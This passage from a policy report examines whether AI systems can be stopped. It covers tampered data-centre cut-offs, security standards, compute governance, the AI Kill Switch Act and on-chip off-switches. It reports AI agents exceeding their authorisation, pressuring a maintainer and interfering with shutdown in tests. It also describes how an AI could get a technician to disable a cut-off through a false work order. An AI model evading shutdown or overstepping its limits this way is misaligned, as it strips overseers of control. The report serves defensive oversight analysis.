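A cut-off is a backup, so losing it does no harm until something else goes wrong. The earlier estimate of a 22% chance that people will need the cut-off during the 45 days it is out of action rests on the assumption that the tampering and the emergency are unrelated. That is fair for a hurried technician, but an attacker may disable the cut-off because he is about to cause the emergency, and then the chance is close to 100%. Losing one button may hardly matter, though, if a second cut-off further up the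 power supply still works, or if the AI system also runs in other buildings.

A hidden fault is weak evidence of intent, since worn contacts and dust can also cause one. If someone caused the fault deliberately, they probably did not want to stop the machines, because they could have done that by pressing the button. Anyone with an interest in keeping the machines running is still a possible suspect, including the site's own managers.

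Somebody has to be there in person to disable a cut-off with tape or resin, but other methods may work remotely. If a safety controller has a network connection, for example, an intruder might be able to change its settings from another country, so investigators should check the network too when a cut-off fails without any physical trace. The access needed also depends on which cut-off was disabled. Visitors and cleaners may be able to reach a button beside an exit without being able to open any server cabinets, whereas somebody who has taped down the switch under a server's lid has had access to the inside of the server.

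The last premise is the weakest, because the person only *may* have done more. Further tampering is certainly possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that sensitive data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it, which makes the chip's processing cores an attractive target for a physical attack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns of attackers who tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation to create hidden ways in. But a technician who silences a faulty leak sensor has no reason to do any of this.

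### Is an investigation worth the cost?

A calculation with made-up numbers helps here, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that inspectors at many sites find 1,000 altered safety devices, and that 2 of the alterations were part of an attack. If the sites keep good records, they might trace 95% of the innocent changes to a work order or to somebody who admits making them. About 50 innocent changes then remain unexplained, along with the 2 hostile ones, so the chance that an unexplained change is hostile is

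2 ÷ 52 ≈ 1 in 26.

If poor records let the sites trace only 20% of the innocent changes, about 798 remain unexplained, and the chance is

2 ÷ 800 = 1 in 400.

An unexplained change is therefore much more informative at a site with good records. The calculation optimistically assumes that hostile changes never have an explanation, but a careful attacker may forge a work order.

Now suppose that a full investigation costs $50,000 and has an even chance of preventing a loss of $100 million. That loss is not extravagant, as IAPS puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. The investigation pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above

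$50,000 ÷ (0.5 × $100,000,000) = 1 in 1,000.

Both of the sites above would be right to investigate. But if only 2 in 100,000 alterations were hostile, the chance that an unexplained one was hostile would be about 1 in 2,500 even with good records, and a full investigation would cost more than it saved. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap steps, such as an hour checking the maintenance log and the access list, and go further only if they fail to explain the change. The calculation also counts only the company's losses, but a dangerous AI system that nobody can switch off could harm many other people. IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach to society.

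### Who might have done it?

There are at least four possible sources of tampering, and the public evidence for them is very uneven.

| Source | Likely reason | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A hurried technician | To finish a job or stop false alarms | Surveys show that this is common in factories, but there appears to be no survey of AI data centres |
| A malicious insider | Revenge, money, ideology or work for a foreign state | Insider crime is a recognised problem, but there appears to be no public case involving a cut-off at an AI data centre |
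| An outside intruder | Theft or sabotage | There are many cases of intrusion through networks, but apparently none of a secretly disabled cut-off at an AI data centre |
| An AI system acting through a person | To avoid a shutdown or finish a task | AI agents have exceeded their authority through software and messages, but there is no known case of physical tampering |

The *hurried technician* is by far the most likely culprit. The tampering will often have an obvious practical benefit, and superiors often know about it, as the German survey found. It can still be serious. Built In's *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* notes that a single act of unauthorised maintenance in a power or cooling area can set off failures across a hall of closely packed equipment.

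A *malicious insider* is allowed in the building, may know the test schedule, and can claim to be a technician in a hurry if someone notices the tape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes "sophisticated insider threats" in its threat model for sites that train the most advanced models. NIST cites compelling evidence that warning signs such as disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. Most disgruntled employees commit no crime, and NIST also warns that searching personnel records for these signs raises privacy concerns.

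Tolerating harmless shortcuts makes the insider's job easier. If half the leak sensors in a hall are already taped over, nobody will ask about one more. Removing the reasons for innocent tampering therefore makes hostile tampering easier to spot.

An *outside intruder* has to break in, pose as a contractor, or interfere with equipment before it arrives. According to IAPS, state-sponsored Chinese groups have penetrated critical American networks and gone undetected for months or years, but they did not need physical access to do it. An intruder who wants to copy a model's weights has little reason to touch a cut-off, since this leaves another trace, but a saboteur who wants equipment to overheat has more reason to, because a working cut-off could limit the damage.

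### Could an AI system get a person to do it?

An AI system can't physically reach the hardware in a data hall, but it might persuade, pay or deceive someone who can. Two cases from 2026 are relevant, though neither involved physical tampering.

In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI afterwards redesigned its emergency response. The agents went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, but they acted only through software.

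In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a second case, in which an AI agent pressured a software maintainer, a person who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept. This is closer to the scenario in which an AI system recruits a technician, because the agent needed a person's cooperation. But its messages were about software, and nobody touched a machine. In laboratory tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, again only through software.

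Getting resin into an emergency stop button is a considerable step beyond these cases. The system would have to know where the button is, find somebody who can reach it, and give that person a reason to act. The easiest reason might be an ordinary work order. Technicians in large data centres take many of their instructions from software, and a request to cover a sensor during cleaning would not surprise anyone. If an AI system could create such requests, the technician might act in good faith and have a work order as evidence. Investigators who find a work order should therefore ask who or what created it.

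Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that are compromised or misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as a distinct form of insider threat. The dangers they name include sabotaged research and models copying themselves out of the site. They expect defences against hostile states to overlap substantially with those needed against such models, but their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. Their expectation seems sensible, though the overlap has limits. A rule that two people must be present makes it harder to bribe one of them, whether a state or an AI model is paying, but it does not help much if both trust the same false work order.

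### What security guidance asks of AI sites

SL5 (Security Level 5) is the highest level on a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, introduced in 2024. It is meant to protect AI systems against the best-resourced state operations, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their standard, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force and is not law. It adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of controls, focusing on those that sites have to plan years ahead.

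The strictest rules apply in "Red Zones", hardened rooms built to American standards for handling secret intelligence. Every system with network access to the protected models has to be in one.

- **Controlled entry.** Every entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that an intruder cannot slip in behind somebody else. Intrusion detection has to cover the entrances and movement inside.
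- **Supervised maintenance.** Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anybody else, including a vendor's engineer, needs a continuous escort from somebody with that clearance, and the site logs everything the visitor does.
- **Hardware integrity checks.** Sites inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical tests. They also test a sample of new accelerators to check that the security features work. The accelerators themselves must detect tampering, and may respond by erasing sensitive data.

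These rules would make it much harder for one person to disable a cut-off in a Red Zone without a witness, and the log would record who had been there. The draft has no requirement on emergency power-off, though this may not be an oversight. Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security standards are also necessary, so a later version may add PE-10.

It is also unclear how far the protection extends along the power supply. Switchgear and generators usually have no network access to a model, so a site could presumably keep them outside the Red Zone and exempt from the two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question. They also let a site choose which part of the construction rules to follow, depending on whether it is worried mainly about theft or also about sabotage and AI systems acting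 on their own. An owner worried only about theft might pay little attention to the cut-offs.

The draft also requires two people to authorise the most sensitive operations on models, but NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of this kind of control when public safety requires an immediate response. For a cut-off, it is sensible to require two people to service, cover or disconnect it, but only one to press it.

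RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built site for running trained models. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The software is fixed, and physical access is restricted. RAND accepts that these constraints make such sites less useful in general, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says they could be built today with proven technology. The stated aims are to keep models and data secret and unaltered, which is different from ensuring that a model can be stopped.

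Official American guidance does not yet cover power equipment. In July, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), with comments due by 25 September. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft lists insiders among the threats but covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, and personnel to a related initiative, and most of a data centre's cut-offs fall within those areas.

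Some researchers want outsiders to be able to check a site's physical security. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes linking cryptographic evidence from the hardware with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, then making the proofs available to third parties. This could help when the suspect is the site's owner, who controls the guards and the records. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats guarding and inspection as prerequisites and does not rely on tamper-evident seals alone. This is wise because practised testers have often got past seals unnoticed.

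### The European rule on evidence of intervention

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in certain hardware. Covering legitimate interventions is useful because the machine can record an intervention without having to classify it, and people can decide later whether there was a good reason for it.

The rule covers only hardware components that transmit signals or data and are relevant for connecting to or accessing software that is critical to the machine's compliance with safety requirements. A separate provision requires evidence of interventions in the software and of changes to the software or its configuration. If somebody connects a laptop to a robot and alters its speed limit, the robot should record it. If somebody tapes over a door switch or pours resin into a stop button, the software and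 its connections are unchanged, so probably neither provision requires a record. Other provisions of the regulation are relevant to such tampering, including one that requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command, but a device often cannot detect that it has been taped over.

The regulation also requires control systems to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine enters service. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. Its only purpose is to show a national authority that the machine complies, when the authority makes a reasoned request.

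These requirements apply from 20 January 2027. A table from IBF Solutions, a machine-safety software company, shows that this date was corrected from 14 January, which older articles often give. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers' associations have asked to delay the cybersecurity provisions, including the one on evidence, until 11 December 2027, when a related law on digital products takes full effect. The associations estimate that compliance would cost over a million euros for each platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation opposes a delay and argues that companies that have not prepared by now would not do so with more time.

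No decision had been made when IBF Solutions last updated its account in March 2026. The EU amended the regulation in July as part of a wider revision of its AI rules, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date and mentions no exception for the evidence rule. A 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document gives the same date. The July amendment mostly concerns AI systems that perform safety functions in machines. A further act, due by 2 August 2028, will move the requirements for these systems into the Machinery Regulation.

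All of this applies to machinery, such as a factory robot or a self-driving warehouse truck. A rack of servers is not machinery in the ordinary sense, so the owner of an AI data centre would probably have to adopt the idea voluntarily.

### How to respond to an unexplained change

The first concern is the safety of people nearby. Until somebody has tested the cut-off, staff should assume that it does not work, put a sign on it and tell the next shift. They also need a substitute, such as a breaker further up the power supply, with a person beside it who has a radio and the authority to open it. Without one, staff should use the normal controls to stop any machine that could injure somebody. An owner who relies on the cut-off to halt an AI system could suspend that system's riskiest work, such as tasks that give agents access to outside computers.

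Investigators can deal with the tape or resin later, once somebody has photographed it, but other evidence may disappear on its own. Suppose a site tests its cut-off every 90 days, finds the tampering at a test, and keeps camera footage for 30 days. The footage from the first 60 days, two-thirds of the period in which the tampering could have happened, is already gone. The number of suspects also grows with the time between tests. If people enter the area 15 times a day, investigators have to go through 1,350 entries after 90 days, but only 105 after a week.

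Investigators should copy the access logs, work orders and footage to storage that neither the facilities staff nor any AI agent at the site can alter. They should also avoid discussing the case on any system a suspect can read, which may rule out the company's usual chat program. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices in the Red Zones of an SL5 site, so investigators could not take pictures there with a phone, and the site needs to have an approved camera ready in advance.

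These tasks involve more than one department. According to Built In, the security team in many organisations monitors access while the safety team manages fire systems and emergency procedures, and the two work separately. The safety inspector who finds the tape may therefore never see the record of who was in the room. Thiergart and colleagues require an insider-threat programme that coordinates information security, physical security, personnel, legal and human-resources staff. That programme would be well suited to run the investigation if it also included someone who understands the cut-off.

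People who maintain the cut-off or gain from keeping the machines running should not be the ones who test it. Testers should measure whether the power goes off at the racks, because an indicator lamp may show only that the signal arrived. They should also test other cut-offs that the same person could have reached, starting with the substitute. A full test interrupts the computers, so the operators may have to move critical services elsewhere first.

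Investigators can begin searching the surrounding hardware with whatever was within arm's reach of the altered device, then widen the search. They compare cables, drives and serial numbers with the inventory and earlier photographs, check the seals, and look for any device that nobody can identify. Accelerators that support *attestation* can prove cryptographically their identity and which firmware (built-in software) they started with. This can reveal altered firmware, but it would not normally reveal a jammed button or a small device attached to a power cable. If investigators find signs of a wider attack, they need to decide whether to save the contents of memory before anyone cuts the power.

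Finally, somebody replaces the damaged part with one from the site's controlled stock, and a second person checks the work. The cut-off returns to service only after it passes another full test. The record should cover what the investigators found, what they could not explain, and any changes to the inspection schedule. If nobody can explain the tampering, inspecting more often for a few months is an easy precaution.

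If a technician bypassed an interlock to silence a troublesome sensor, the owner should fix the sensor and be careful about punishment. Deliberately leaving colleagues in danger may deserve a penalty, but technicians who expect to lose their jobs over a minor bypass will not admit to it. More innocent changes would then go unexplained, making hostile ones harder to find among them.

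## How much control over an AI system does control of its hardware give?

An AI model can act only while a chip is running it, so switching off every machine running a copy would stop it, however capable it was. But people may not know where all those machines are, may be unable to reach them, or may have no right to switch them off. Switching them off also doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as starting programs on other people's computers.

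### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. Their main concern is who gets to train the most advanced models. Stopping a model that is already running is a different problem, and some of these properties help with it much more than others.

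Compute is *detectable* because large AI data centres need so much power and space. Sastry and colleagues mention a cluster of 20,000 accelerators that draws more than 25 MW, even without its networking, storage and cooling. Sites have grown since then, and the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana draws about 30 times as much, which nobody could hide from the grid operator. But an outsider can't tell from a satellite picture which models run inside a data centre. They need information from the owner, which raises privacy problems because most data centres also do other work.

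Compute is *excludable* because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Software is much harder to withhold once it is public. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Exclusion still works on a large scale in 2026, though it can be crude. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone.

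Compute is *quantifiable* because people can count chips and measure how fast they calculate. Lawmakers already make use of this. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. If renting an accelerator costs $2 an hour (an illustrative price), that is 50 million accelerator-hours, or

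50,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 2,500 hours

on a cluster of 20,000, which is about three and a half months. The measure gets less reliable with time, because chips become cheaper and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Sastry and colleagues put the doubling time for the performance that a given sum buys at two to two and a half years. At that pace, a $100 million training run would cost about $50 million two or so years later, and an equally capable model could fall below the threshold.

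The *supply chain* is concentrated because very few companies can do some of the steps. Sastry and colleagues report that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. These market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Nvidia's may be lower now that large cloud companies design more of their own accelerators. A rival to ASML would take longer to appear than a rival to Nvidia, because the printing machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

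Control of the supply chain works slowly, however. A government that blocks sales of new accelerators can limit what a developer can train in a year or two, but the accelerators already installed keep running. In an emergency, excludability matters most, provided that somebody knows which machines to switch off.

### One site, many sites and open weights

Physical control is decisive when a company keeps the only copy of an unreleased model at one site. Cutting off the grid, the batteries and the generators stops the model from running anywhere until the power returns. The same applies to an agent that breaks out of its test environment, as long as its model still runs only on that site's accelerators.

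The condition that only one copy exists is hard to meet, given backups and the risk of theft. Physical control is more reliable during training, because the accelerators in a large run are usually all in one place. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many data centres.

Physical control is only partial when a service is spread over many sites. Suppose that a model runs at 20 sites, and that an attempt to cut the power at any one of them has a 95% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

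0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

Suppose an AI service is spread equally across 20 sites, and an attempt to shut down each site has a 95% chance of success. On average, one site stays on. Losing the other 19 removes 95% of the service's capacity, which may be enough if the danger comes from the number of copies running. If the danger is that any copy survives, one remaining site could defeat the effort. Even with a 99% chance at each site, the chance of stopping all 20 is only about 82% if the attempts are independent. They probably would not be, since a mistaken list of sites or a shared fault in the cut-offs could affect several sites at once.

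Physical control is nearly useless for withdrawing a model whose weights are public. Sastry and colleagues note that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen accelerators. They describe a server with eight accelerators that draws about 10 kilowatts. Four such servers, with 32 accelerators in total, would draw about 40 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten homes at peak demand and too little to identify from satellite images. People can often also compress a model to run on less powerful hardware.

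Control of hardware still gives some control over how widely people use a public model, because anyone who wants to run thousands of copies has to own or rent a data centre. If investigators can trace harmful activity to a particular cloud company, the company can shut off the customer responsible, though copies elsewhere will keep running. Sastry and colleagues compare this to shutting down the servers behind a website that sells illegal drugs when its owner is anonymous.

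Theft can also turn a model held at one site into one with unknown copies within a few hours, and there is no reliable way to reverse this. Physical control is therefore most useful before a developer releases a model, while the weights are in few places and under guard. Even then, a single copy can do damage that continues after it is shut down. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone design a dangerous pathogen, since the design can still spread.

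### Who can stop the machines?

Often one company owns the accelerators, another runs the model on them, and a separate authority can order a shutdown. Amazon, for example, provides compute to Anthropic, and the June order came from a government department that had neither the hardware nor the passwords.

| Form of control | Who may have it | How it stops a model | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
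| Holding the hardware | A data-centre owner or cloud company | Opening breakers or unplugging the network | A disabled cut-off, or copies elsewhere |
| Operating it remotely | The developer of the model | Commands to the servers | Faulty or hostile software, or lost passwords |
| Legal authority | A government or court | An order to one of the others | Refusal, delay, a legal challenge or a national border |

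In June, Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide after receiving a legally authorized letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It did so remotely, without anybody touching a breaker. Inspectors could not have visited so many machines that quickly. But the letter worked because Anthropic complied and its servers responded to its commands. There was no suggestion that either model resisted, so the episode is good evidence of how fast a willing company can act but very little evidence about a hostile AI system.

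The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article opposing a government kill switch, opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI system attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, so its operators can no longer reach it remotely. If the system were running at a single known site, someone there could still cut the power, because a breaker does not need a password. A physical cut-off is most valuable in this situation, and tape or resin on it would do the most harm.

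A person in the data hall might not know which breaker to open, though. A cloud company rents its accelerators to many customers and may not know what each is running, while the developer knows which model is dangerous but may have no staff in the building. A shutdown plan would need a current list of the racks that run each model, which people can still read when the servers are down. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, described an off-switch for advanced AI as a combination of technical, institutional and legal capability. He was speaking of agreements to restrict AI development in general, but a single data centre needs the same three things.

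The legal part of the June order was also in dispute. Rozenshtein thinks that the Commerce Department most likely relied on export-control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without the usual public consultation. The rules cover "technology", and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. He distinguishes three things that the department might have been trying to control:

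- *The weights* fit the rules best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a restriction would mainly affect a company's foreign employees.
- *Dangerous answers* might count as technology if they help someone build controlled products, such as tools for cyberattacks.
- *Access to the running model* is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a separate bill to cover remote access.

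An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objects that the letter named the two models but did not mention individual answers or the products they might help to build. It also doubts the argument that giving a user access to a model amounts to releasing the technology because the user could train an imitation on the model's answers. The dispute matters beyond Anthropic's case because an official who can physically reach a data centre, or persuade its owner to act, may still have no legal power to stop the model.

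### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the US government explicit power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also meet the $100 million threshold for computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year.

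Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to make rules that require these companies to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down entirely

The bill does not require a physical switch. A company could apparently meet all four requirements with software, unless the rules demanded more. In the table's terms, the bill gives the government legal authority and leaves the operation to the company. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would not get direct access to a developer's servers.

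The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
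- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Loss of control includes cases where a system subverts a shutdown mechanism or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Access to the weights is an especially useful warning sign because it could let a model held at one site copy itself elsewhere.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Keeping the weights preserves evidence and makes the shutdown reversible, but the site still has to guard them. The government must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, so officials could rely on the company's data and never visit the data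 centre. An inspection would be much more convincing for a dangerous system, because an AI that controls the servers might also control the data they report.

Ordinary violations carry a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. How much these penalties would deter a company depends on its revenue. A $20 million penalty would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion a year. The larger company might lose less money by paying than by stopping, although refusing an emergency order could have other consequences, including a civil action by the Justice Department.

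### Would the bill cover a disabled cut-off?

Putting tape or resin on a cut-off might count as a covered incident, but the wording is unclear. The clause on shutdown instructions does not specify who must interfere, so it could cover a manager who blocks a shutdown, unlike the clause on concealment, which applies only to the AI system itself. But the shutdown clause refers to interference with an *instruction*. If somebody jams a button with resin on Monday and nobody orders a shutdown until Friday, it is hard to say that anyone interfered with an instruction before Friday.

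A company could also violate its duty to maintain a shutdown capability by leaving a button disabled if it relied on that button, but a company that planned to shut down through software alone would probably break no rule. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to find and repair faults, but a site could go without a working cut-off for weeks after the problem is discovered, with no penalty for the company.

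The bill also does not require testing of the shutdown capability, although the Secretary might add that requirement by rule. The bill requires verification only after an emergency order, so a hidden failure might not be discovered until the shutdown is needed.

The bill may also fail to cover incidents that begin in testing. Covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the systems must be available to third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began during an internal evaluation, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would cover such a case. The bill's sponsors might answer that the agents left the test when they entered another company's systems, and the bill does define red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.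 But it doesn't define "other structured testing". The Secretary could extend the bill to more companies and systems by rule, but has no express power to remove the exemption for testing.

### The bill's prospects and its rivals

Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the term ended on 3 January, because otherwise supporters would have to start again in the next Congress. President Trump has not been encouraging about regulation. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

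The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first, though a system hiding its intentions can count as one. The FRONTIER Act would also license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Its sponsors and Lieu disagree about whether federal rules should prevent states from adopting stricter ones.

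Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would ask NIST to develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. This could help with services spread over many sites, because people have to find an agent before they can switch it off. It would not stop an agent directly.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that it would require companies building advanced AI to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. Companies that broke the ban might have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction. Unlike a power cut, this would destroy the company's stored weights, but not copies it no longer controlled. Scripps News gives the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

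### The dispute over who may order a shutdown

Many people who oppose these powers accept that companies should be able to stop their own systems, but object to letting the government give the order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified.

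The June order supports the worry about disruption. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that the order came with no warning or transition period. It was supposed to keep the models away from people who might use them for cyberattacks, but it also took them away from people who defend against such attacks. The government lifted the order several weeks later.

The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this. It would require the Secretary to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the system, disabling a single ability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary would not have to adopt any of these measures, and moving a service to a backup works only if its operator has already prepared one.

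The danger of abuse is harder to dismiss. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told *Reason* magazine that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026)). His colleagues there ask whether the government now has a kill switch for every AI company whenever someone finds a vulnerability, which all software has. The circumstances of the June order lend some support to these concerns. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyberattack abilities.

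Supporters can reply that the government used this power without the bill, so rejecting the bill would not remove the power. A statute could at least set conditions on its use. The AI Kill Switch Act requires consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and a report to Congress on every order. Rozenshtein himself argues that Congress should establish meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

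The safeguards in this bill are fairly thin, though. A company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but only from the same Secretary who gave the order. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary does not respond within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. It makes sense for the order to take effect at once, because one that waited for the court would be useless against a fast-moving AI system. It would also be reasonable for the order to expire after a few days unless a court extended it, but the bill does not provide for this. The bill also leaves the export-control powers in place, so an official who found the bill's conditions inconvenient might still send a letter like the one in June.

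The triggers could also be hard to apply. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage is a clear threshold once investigators have established the cause, but "a goal that is not intended" is much vaguer. Read literally, it might cover a chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking, although few people would want to shut down a major service for that. The requirement that the response be proportionate should rule out the most absurd orders, but it does not settle disputes over the evidence.

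The dispute in June was about evidence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said a tester had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, asks what evidence anyone should need before throwing such a switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but much of the evidence would come from the company that stood to lose from a shutdown. An independent assessor with access to the logs would help, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed organisations might be able to fill that role.

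Thierer also doubts that the government could use this authority fast enough, and thinks it might create a "false baseline of safety" in which companies meet the official requirement and do no more. The June order took only hours, which partly answers the concern about speed. But officials still need time to discover the problem and consult each other, and Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. The worry about a false baseline seems right if the rules require only a documented procedure, but it would be weaker if they required regular tests in which the power is actually cut.

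The timing gives little support to the concern, also reported by Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. The earlier date may also explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

No American order can reach every copy of every model. In *Lawfare*, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the United States can regulate AI at home but cannot stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls. CEPA adds that Chinese competitors gained ground while Anthropic's models were unavailable. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, would probably not cover a company that only publishes a model's weights and earns little from it. Such a company could not recall downloaded copies anyway.

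This is a good argument against relying on a shutdown power alone, but a weaker one against having it. The most capable models usually start out in a small number of large data centres, where authorities can enforce the law and operators can cut the power. Whether a developer can still stop a model later depends largely on how well it guards the weights and whether it publishes them.

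## Can a cut-off be built into the chip and protected from tampering?

A breaker in a data hall can't cut power to accelerators that somebody has stolen or smuggled abroad, and it doesn't help if the owner refuses to use it. Some researchers therefore want to put the cut-off inside the accelerator, where it would travel with the chip and be hard to disable with tape or resin. Engineers could probably build one from ordinary circuits, but there appears to be no public record of an AI accelerator that contains one.

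### How the embedded off-switch would work

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits called security blocks through each accelerator. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and allows it only while the block has a recent authorisation. The authorisation comes from an outside party, perhaps a national regulator or a group of countries under a treaty. Petrie leaves open how that party would decide. The process has five steps:

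1. The block generates a *nonce*, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip sends the nonce to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
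5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working.

A public key can check a signature but can't create one, so someone who takes the chip apart won't find a secret they could use to forge licences. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and each block used two licences a day, they would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any of the earlier ones at about 1 in 10^25.

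The blocks need permission to continue rather than a command to stop, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A factory saw's safety circuit works the same way. Unlike putting resin in an emergency stop button, blocking the chip's communications therefore brings a stop closer instead of preventing it.

### What thousands of blocks are worth

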